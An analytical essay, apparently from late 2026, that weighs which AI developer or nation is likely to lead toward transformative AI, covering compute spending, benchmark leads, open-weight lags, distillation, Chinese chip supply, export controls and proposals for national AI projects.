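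*SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reports that SpaceX invested $19.6 billion in the same quarter, including $16.4 billion in AI. The company expects to invest $35–40 billion in the fourth quarter.

OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to support them. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. According to Pejic, OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion and Anthropic's was $17 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in that quarter. Epoch finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

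Anthropic has promised to spend far more. Its filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). About $70.7 billion of this is due within twelve months of 30 September 2026.

Anthropic's flotation on 19 November was the largest in history. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, and seven companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, which gives the widely reported total of $107.3 billion. The founders sold 23.6 million of the shares, so the company received roughly $105 billion before fees. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists the private buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All seven make chips or rent them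 out, so some of their money will probably come back to them as orders.

*Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (Digitec, 2026) reports that Anthropic already held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. With the new money, it could pay the next year's commitments more than three times over, but only about a quarter of its total commitments. It has to cover the rest from revenue or borrowing.

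Pejic's conclusion that the race is now between Anthropic and Google seems premature. Pejic reasons that OpenAI is losing much more money and can't yet sell shares to the public. But OpenAI is still seeking private investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and had more compute than Anthropic at the last count.

Anthropic's rise also weakens the claim that money will stay with the developers that have it now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines the company's expansion and judges that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute. In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned 40 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, though this fell to $1.70 in the third (PYMNTS, *Anthropic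 Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*, 2026). Its models attracted customers, and the revenue and investment that followed paid for more chips, so a developer's compute may be as much a result of its success as a cause.

### What xAI's money bought

xAI is the nearest thing to an experiment on what money can do. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, when OpenAI and Google already had advanced models. By the end of 2025, it had about half as much compute as Anthropic. Outside estimates put the training compute of its Grok 3 model, released in February 2025, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out the same month. A rich newcomer could therefore train a model on the largest scale of the day within two years.

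Money has not given xAI a lasting lead. Sriram describes Grok as overshadowed by the models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The gap is hard to express in months because xAI's latest model has no ECI score, but SpaceX's accounts give some idea of it. SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $7.6 billion, mostly from renting computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. In *AI #196*, the blogger thezvi thinks SpaceX should probably give up on its own models and concentrate on supplying compute.

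In the spring of 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of its first large data centre, Colossus 1, and part of Colossus 2. According to Anthropic's filing, its deals with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. This closely matches Lifland's suggestion that a company with better AI could buy chips from companies with weaker models. If the best developer can rent its rivals' chips, owning the most chips is less of an advantage.

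But a developer that rents its chips can lose them. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. SpaceX could then take back the capacity for Grok, perhaps just when Anthropic needed it most for research. SpaceX would lose a great deal of rent, so it might do this only if it thought its own models could win.

xAI is an imperfect test of the compute view. It had the least compute of the five developers in Epoch's table, so its failure to lead is what the view would predict. A harder test would come if SpaceX built its 10 extra gigawatts in 2027, kept them for itself and still fell behind.

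### When less compute was enough

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a difficult case for the view that the largest training run produces the best model. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was the better model. OpenAI has published neither figure. The researchers suggested that reinforcement learning had come to improve models more per unit of compute than additional pretraining did. Reinforcement learning still used only a small part of training compute, so OpenAI could increase it several times over on a smaller model and still use less compute in total than it had for GPT-4.5.

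Defenders of the compute view can reply that this saving was temporary. Once reinforcement learning uses much of a developer's compute, improving a model this way also requires many more chips. The researchers expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Qian cites estimates that compute has shifted from pretraining to later training, which suggests that the saving has ended. A chip shortage may even have encouraged OpenAI to make GPT-5 small, since larger models cost more to run for hundreds of millions of users.

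Meta's record is harder for compute advocates to explain. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says that only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars a frontier model needs, and that three of them have achieved little by doing so. It blames Meta's trouble on dysfunction and frequent changes of leadership, and says that the company has never produced a leading general-purpose model. Meta's largest attempt, Behemoth, was disappointing. Compute advocates can point out that Meta used many of its chips for other purposes and turned decisively to frontier AI only in late 2025. Even so, its AI laboratory had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of that year, by Epoch's central estimates, but much weaker results.

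Anthropic reached the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026 after starting the year with less compute than OpenAI, and probably less than Google DeepMind. In both 2024 and 2025, Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing.

The gap in research compute may have been narrower. If OpenAI used half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for research, it had about 0.9 million. Anthropic's research share was at least 52 per cent in early 2025 and at least 66 per cent a year later, which would give it between 0.6 and 0.8 million. It has also expanded faster since then, partly with Google's chips. Anthropic's success therefore shows that a company can overtake better-supplied rivals if it has enough compute and uses it well, not that compute is unimportant.

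The developer with the most chips may have a greater advantage in future than it has had so far. At the end of 2025, the five leading American developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so each could expand by renting chips that would otherwise have gone to other uses. In a hypothetical scenario from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute between them and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. They would use about 80 per cent of the supply within five years. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly than that, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Once the spare supply runs out, a developer that gets more chips will increasingly leave fewer for its rivals, and long contracts signed years earlier could matter more than the money a company has at the time.

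## The case that several developers arrive together

Even if chips become very scarce, the leading developers will still know roughly how their rivals build models, so some observers expect two or more of them to cross any important threshold within months of each other. Customers and governments would then soon have a choice of suppliers, and it would matter less which developer was first.

The economist Brad DeLong writes in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the best model's lead over the rest has really shrunk from 26 per cent to 6 per cent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all business. These figures appear to be percentages of ECI scores. Such percentages mean little, because adding 100 points to every score would shrink them without changing the gaps between models. Gaps measured in months are better evidence.

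### Kasten's three-month race

*Dave Kasten's AGI-by-2027 vignette* describes a race with a close finish. Kasten, a former McKinsey consultant, wrote the story in late 2024 at a 90-minute workshop led by Kokotajlo, Lifland and two others. He says he holds it very loosely and did not mean his choice of winner as a serious prediction.

In the story, Anthropic builds AGI in the first half of 2027, and it works on the first attempt. Kasten defines AGI as a system that matches the best humans at every mental task while being faster and cheaper. OpenAI is about three months behind, Meta six, and Google nine to twelve. Everyone in the industry can see AGI coming, because several companies have released systems that nearly qualify.

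The companies are close because they all followed the same ideas. When making models bigger seemed to stop working, they copied OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering. Over the next two years, each company used early automated researchers to test many ways of improving a finished model with extra software, which took little training compute. They also learned to train better on the data they had, generated synthetic data, and bought private data from other businesses.

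In Kasten's scenario, Anthropic wins only because its staff feel safe enough to speak openly, which makes its last few go/no-go decisions slightly better and faster. Kasten says that in many other versions of the future, OpenAI, Google, Meta or even a start-up with one clever trick would have won.

Anthropic doesn't hide its success from the government or the public. It uses most of the system's capacity for research and gives customers access gradually, at first through a sealed facility that releases results only on paper. It also shares its private safety methods with competitors, because it knows they are close behind and fears that one of them will build an AGI with dangerous goals.

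Anthropic's three-month lead matters little in this story because superintelligence takes another ten years. Kasten thinks superintelligence would require an enormous expansion of data centres, which gives other developers time to catch up. One reader replied that they could not see what would hold progress back for so long, and Kasten agreed that this might be the weakest part of the story. If AGI could speed up research enough to produce superintelligence within months, a three-month lead might matter a great deal.

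### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as 17 changes of lead, but Epoch was counting models, and a company's new model often replaces its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI led for more than six months without a break. It led again from April until at least early October 2025, with four models in succession. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes between companies from GPT-4 to the record of 174 in November 2026. After GPT-4's long lead ended, a company held the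 lead for roughly three months on average.

The top scores stayed close together for most of 2026. The table combines Epoch's June data with later scores from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and from Epoch's October and November newsletters. The score for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Parekh.

| Date in 2026 | Highest-scoring model | Best model from another company | Gap in points |
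|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | Claude Fable 5, 161.0 | 0.3 |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra, 166 | Claude Fable 5.1, 164 | 2 |
| 23 October | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | Claude Opus 5.5, 169 | 0 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | 5 |
| 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | GPT-6.2 Astra, about 174 | about 0 |

Anthropic's five-point lead in November equaled about four months of progress at the usual pace, yet OpenAI apparently closed it in eight days. OpenAI can't have done four months of research in that time, so GPT-6.2 Astra must have been nearly ready when Anthropic released its model. The gap in points between two released models is therefore a poor guide to how long the trailing company will take to catch up.

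Other measures show close competition. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 joint first on its index, although Astra cost about 40 per cent as much to run. Two months later, Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, PYMNTS reported. Three companies had therefore held or shared first place within about ten weeks.

Which developer leads can also depend on the subject. Lee found that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics in September but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. If several companies do arrive together, they may have different strengths, and one could have the first automated coder while another has the best scientist.

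### How far to trust the scores

The ECI treats each benchmark as having a difficulty and each model as having a capability, and estimates all of them together. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which can be written as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. New results can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, which also changes the scores of models tested months ago. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 points in September to 169 in October, though OpenAI had not released a new version.

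The uncertainty in the scores is often larger than the gap between the leaders. In June, Epoch's error range was 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 158 to 169 for Claude Fable 5. Epoch still counted any higher score as a new leader. It says several stays at the top would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

In November Epoch adopted a Bayesian method. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that it gives better-justified error ranges and allows direct comparisons between models. The method produces many sets of scores consistent with the test results, and the probability that one model is better than another is the share of these sets in which it scores higher. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72 per cent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The probability that Astra is more capable than Claude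 Fable 5.1, which was only three points lower in October, is 99 per cent. Small differences can evidently be meaningful when two models have taken enough of the same tests.

Perfect scores cause another problem. The curve approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. The usual solution is to replace 100 per cent with a slightly lower score, but the choice of score affects the capability estimate. Under the formula above, a score of 99.9 per cent puts a model about 50 per cent further above the benchmark's difficulty than a score of 99 per cent does. Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that Epoch's new results depend on this choice. The problem will grow as the best models reach perfect scores on more tests.

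These doubts weaken the claim that the lead keeps changing hands, because some of the changes were probably noise. They matter much less to the claim that the leaders are close. If Epoch can't tell which of two models is better, the companies that made them are about level, at least in what they have released.

### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models show how far methods have spread beyond the richest companies. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, whose parameters are private, by an average of four months and 8 points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

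Those two figures don't quite match, because at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures at the frontier, 8 points would take almost seven months. Lags in months depend heavily on when companies release their models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 152.7. Google had passed that score with Gemini 3 Pro seven months earlier.

Eight points is also a bigger difference in ability than "four months" suggests. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model can complete half the time. If that still holds, the best closed models can handle tasks about three times as long.

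Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but releasing the parameters doesn't explain why Chinese developers are behind. In Epoch's June data, the leading ones trailed GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3, by similar margins whether or not they released their parameters. Alibaba's closed model Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2, only half a point above GLM-5.2, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.4 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 149.7.

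DeepSeek's V4-Pro almost exactly matched GPT-5's score eight and a half months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used about 10^25 FLOP to train V4-Pro, roughly a seventh of its estimate for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. A follower that can reach the same level with a fraction of the compute can stay within a year of the leader without matching its spending.

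The true gap may be wider than the index shows. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. When Epoch tried to hand its own work to AI, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks that the best closed models did well.

In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. They compared models on a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's closed models GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

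A model six months behind the leaders can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe an offline experiment in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but many users had not yet received, and these fixes pointed to the flaws. The same method failed against Chrome. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved customers can use, did something harder by finding 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS.

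### How a lead leaks

Rivals can learn from a leader in at least four ways, even if nobody steals the model itself.

Published papers let developers build on each other's work. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a design in which a model weighs each word in a passage against the others. OpenAI, which became Google's most serious competitor, built its first GPT model on this design the following year and later based its main product on it. The big American companies now publish much less about their best models, so developers can learn less from papers than they once did, although several Chinese developers still explain their methods in detail.

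Researchers who change employers know which experiments failed and which worked, and that can save the new employer months. California, where most of the American developers are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Anthropic is the best example of what such moves can lead to. Its founders came from OpenAI and included Dario Amodei, who had led research there, and Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. About three years after they founded the company, its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, which had long been the top model.

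In **distillation**, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to train Alpaca, a small model based on one of Meta's, for less than $600.

Alpaca was a crude copy, far from the frontier. Companies are more worried about competitors distilling their models on a huge scale. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, but it didn't publish the evidence. A company can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding its model's reasoning from customers. It can't prevent distillation entirely while it sells the model's answers.

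**Research is easier when you know that an approach works.** In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and showed that training a model to reason at length made it much better at mathematics and programming. It kept the method private and hid most of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, the following January. An updated R1 scored 142.0 on the ECI in May 2025, less than a point below the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released five months earlier. Google had already passed o1 in March. Competitors had other clues, including earlier published research, so we can't tell how much time OpenAI's demonstration saved them.

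Distillation and proof by example both depend on the leader making its model public. A company that kept its best system private would prevent distillation and delay proof by example.

### What companies keep inside

The main objection to this view is that public rankings compare only models that outsiders can use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them, and that the companies may never release some of them. AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable workers, so a system that can do their work may be worth more to a company if it is used internally than if it is sold. The company furthest ahead might also release less to keep competitors from learning what its system can do.

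Little is known about how large the gap between internal use and release already is. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this, and quote an international AI safety report on how little is known about internal deployment in general. But some release dates suggest how misleading the public record can be.

OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. In the meantime, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the ECI from o1. Google led among released models for about three weeks, even though OpenAI had already announced a model that would beat Gemini by more than two points. The December version of o3 may have been weaker than the one OpenAI released, but anyone relying on released models would probably still have been wrong about which developer was ahead.

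Google's position changed even more suddenly in the autumn of 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in early September, scored 157, twelve points (about ten months of progress) below GPT-6 Astra's October score. By mid-October the public could use Gemini 4 Argon, which was only three points behind Astra. Flash models are smaller and cheaper, so the first comparison made Google look worse than it was. Google must also have been far along in developing Argon while its latest public model was still at 157.

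Similar gaps probably exist at other companies. The forecasting company FutureSearch says that the leading developers release new models every two to six weeks while explicitly holding back stronger ones for internal research. OpenAI's unreleased model from November appears to be one of those held back. This doesn't establish that any company has a large hidden lead, since its competitors may be holding back equally good models.

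Release dates misstate one company's lead over another only when the two wait different lengths of time to release their finished models. Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, but one finished its model five months earlier and the other finished one month earlier. The rankings show a tie, although the first company was four months ahead in training. If both had waited three months, neither would have been ahead. Outsiders rarely know when either company finished its model.

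Secrecy could also lengthen a lead. Competitors can't distil a model they have no access to, and they are less likely to try an expensive approach if they don't know it has worked. They can still hire people who know about the approach, but the leading company can limit how many of its staff know. It can use the extra time to improve its next model with the current one.

Holding a model back is expensive, though. The company loses sales to competitors, who can spend the money on chips, and its investors may start to wonder why it has fallen behind. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on revenue from their newest models, so a long gap between releases is difficult for them. Google could wait more easily because it has other profitable businesses, so a few months without a release would be weak evidence that it had fallen behind.

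## The case for a Chinese developer or a government project

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders, but copying methods that already work helps a developer only while someone else is ahead. To reach transformative AI first, a Chinese developer would have to make its own advances at the frontier or catch up while the Americans slowed down. A national project could also get there first if the Chinese or American government merged, directed or took over private developers.

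### The Chinese contenders

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) have released some of China's strongest models. ByteDance, which created TikTok, is another contender because it appears to have access to a lot of computing power.

The Chinese developers all have far less money than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. DeepSeek also had one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025, according to Qian. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five biggest American cloud companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, against $102 billion for China's major technology companies.

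The Chinese government makes up some of the difference. *Full Stack* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, describes an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, subsidised computing power and state-backed laboratories. RAND expected this support to keep China in "at least a close second place". It also found that the government cares more about using AI in industries such as manufacturing and healthcare than about reaching AGI first.

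### Where China gets its chips

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026 and a third of its compute suitable for training the most advanced models.

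The estimates below use different methods and cover different periods, so they can't be added together.

| Source of compute | Estimate in H100-equivalents | Period | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production | 880,000 | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Chips smuggled into China | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) | Up to the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Chips rented abroad and suitable for frontier training | about 1.2 million | November 2026 | ChinaTalk |
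| Nvidia's production, for comparison | 23 million | 2026 | Epoch AI |

**Chips made in China.** Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Its most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies a chip with data fast enough to keep it running without delays. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year would raise this to only about 11 per cent. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

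The software for Chinese chips is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. But they can train on Chinese chips at a higher cost. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible.

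Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of what Chinese chips can do in practice. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts. Its computing power is 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2, and less than 5 per cent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Epoch measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate the site's power use. It combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales.

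Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger site than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia and possibly used by ByteDance, with 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch expects the site to reach 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027, about a third of what Colossus 2 has now.

**Smuggled and rented chips.** The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have found ways around this. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with smuggling, though it isn't proof. Renting was easier, because for years American law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies now rent about as much compute suitable for frontier training as Anthropic used in total at the end of 2025.

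On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents. Existing data centres have 90 days to get licences. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend content, such as videos, and does not yet cover data centres inside the United States.

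ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, the rule would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month for each 10 per cent of the country's rented compute it stops. A six-month delay would therefore require stopping roughly half of the rented compute. The delay in model quality would probably be shorter, since Chinese developers can also learn from American models. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule strictly.

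Washington could also let China buy far more chips than Huawei can make. Since January 2026 it has considered applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese customers, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. China's chances of taking the lead this decade may therefore depend more on US export policy than on its own chip production.

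### Better methods and more electricity

Chinese developers have stayed close behind American ones with much less compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. According to Heffernan's account of its work, the institute calculates that a 16-fold advantage would normally produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers cut that lead roughly in half by distilling American models.

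If that is right, much of China's apparent efficiency comes from following other developers. Distillation can bring a developer close to the best model on the market, but it helps less with building a better one, which takes original research and the chips to test new ideas. A Chinese developer might still discover a method that needs far less compute, but it would have to stop American companies from copying the method and running it on many more chips.

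Electricity is China's clearest advantage. China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, which also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. Heffernan, who writes about investment, expects energy to decide the contest. Huawei can make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, if there is enough power to run them.

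But Heffernan also estimates that all the Huawei chips made since 2025 could use no more than about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026, so extra power is of little use for AI without more chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Nvidia's latest chips are also about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese data centre using Huawei chips would do about 40 per cent as much computing as an American one with the same power. Electricity could matter much more in the 2030s if Chinese chip production grows and American companies can't connect new data centres to the grid.

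### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

The best-known argument that policy will decide the outcome comes from Anthropic's paper *2028* (May 2026). Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it discusses, and its proposals would restrict their access to chips, protect its own models from copying and promote American AI abroad. The argument could still be right, but Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason to check it carefully.

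Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and considers compute the most important ingredient. It accepts that Chinese developers have world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but says they lack the chips to compete. It thinks they have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping these practices. The lead could grow, because more chips allow more experiments and better models help with the research.

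In Anthropic's first scenario, governments close the loopholes, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028. American AI spreads through the world economy, and the lead gives Washington leverage in negotiations with Beijing, including on AI safety.

In the second scenario, governments leave the loopholes open or relax the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China's companies, armed forces and security services adopt Chinese models faster than their American counterparts adopt American models. Chinese companies sell cheap AI and data centres abroad, and Chinese hackers gain access to critical infrastructure around the world.

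In its introduction to the paper, Anthropic warns that China could overtake America, but in the detailed version of the second scenario, the United States still builds the best models. China gains the advantage by using slightly weaker ones more widely. The paper therefore gives more support to the idea that a small American lead might not matter than to the idea that a Chinese developer would be first.

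### Doubts about the race

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes most of this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He points out that Anthropic's chief executive had earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and he sees no good reason to treat the next two years as decisive. He studied more than ten technologies with many uses, including electricity, and found that they took decades to change economies and armies. He also doesn't think China would be especially quick to adopt AI, since its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

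Ding also thinks chip controls could backfire by encouraging China to build an independent chip industry. Beijing seems to want one. Heffernan cites a Reuters report that regulators have told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

The disagreement is largely about when transformative AI will arrive. If it arrives by 2028, the export controls favour the United States, because Huawei has almost no chance of replacing the missing American chips by then, according to Epoch's estimates. If it takes until the late 2030s, a Chinese chip industry that the controls helped to create could be competitive. One reader of Ding's essay objected that Ding barely considers the possibility of AI improving itself very quickly. Ding's history of slow adoption is better evidence about when AI will change the economy than about who will build the most capable system.

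Qian argues, as a separate objection, that people in Washington mistake China's ambitions and resources for AI capability, and so overestimate how close it is to winning. For example, prominent researchers have returned to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. She also asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

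### What a stolen model would give China

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China tries to overcome its shortage of chips by centralising research and stealing a model. In mid-2026, it has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent, its leading developer, is six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leader decides to nationalise AI research. Companies first share ideas, and by the end of the year they share models and divide work between their data centres. The government sends more than 80 per cent of new chips to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, where DeepCent's researchers will eventually live and work.

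China's intelligence services also plan to steal OpenBrain's *weights*, the trained parameters that make up a model. The file is several terabytes and is stored on well-protected servers. The spies expect only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. Acting early would get them a weaker model, but OpenBrain's defences might become too strong if they wait. They take Agent-2 in February 2027. An AI that monitors OpenBrain's network notices the transfer, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. These do little damage because China has cut the site off from outside networks.

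The theft saves DeepCent the time and cost of training its own Agent-2. DeepCent can run the model immediately, train it further and use it for research. Agent-2 also helps DeepCent's engineers use their mismatched chips more efficiently, and within about a month they nearly match the Americans' efficiency.

But DeepCent still has only half of OpenBrain's compute, so it can run fewer copies of Agent-2 and test fewer ideas. It also doesn't get the improvements that OpenBrain makes after the theft. OpenBrain has Agent-3 a month later, and DeepCent is two months behind that summer. Even after stealing a rival's model, a developer with less compute would probably need that rival to slow down before it could take the lead.

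China's real plans are less centralised. Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers* describes a large new cluster on former farmland and an effort to link scattered data centres into one network. However, a Chinese vice-minister quoted in The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) said the national computing network was meant to make computing power affordable for small businesses. That is very different from giving most new chips to one developer. In *AI 2027*, the Tianwan site has the equivalent of 2 million H100s by February 2027, about 16 times the computing power of the Inner Mongolian site that ByteDance may use.

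### An American national project

Proposals for an American national project are often modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI.

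A merged project could combine the developers' chips and researchers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times as many as OpenAI alone. The project could avoid repeating experiments across the three companies, and the government could protect the project's models with military-grade security. But the project would have to combine software written for different chips and persuade researchers to work for the state. It would also end the competition that has pushed these companies to improve quickly.

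*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Cost is one reason to doubt the comparison. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or very roughly $35 billion today. Five American technology companies invested more than six times that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The government doesn't need to create an AI industry, so its main contribution might be coordination, security or faster permits for power plants.

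The US government is working more closely with AI developers but hasn't taken control of them. In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the national laboratories' supercomputers and data to apply AI to science. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) describes two further directives from June 2026. One invites developers to let the government examine their strongest models up to 30 days before launch, but doesn't require it. Trump had abandoned an earlier version with a 90-day review after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks objected that it would slow American companies down. The other directive is meant to get the best commercial AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

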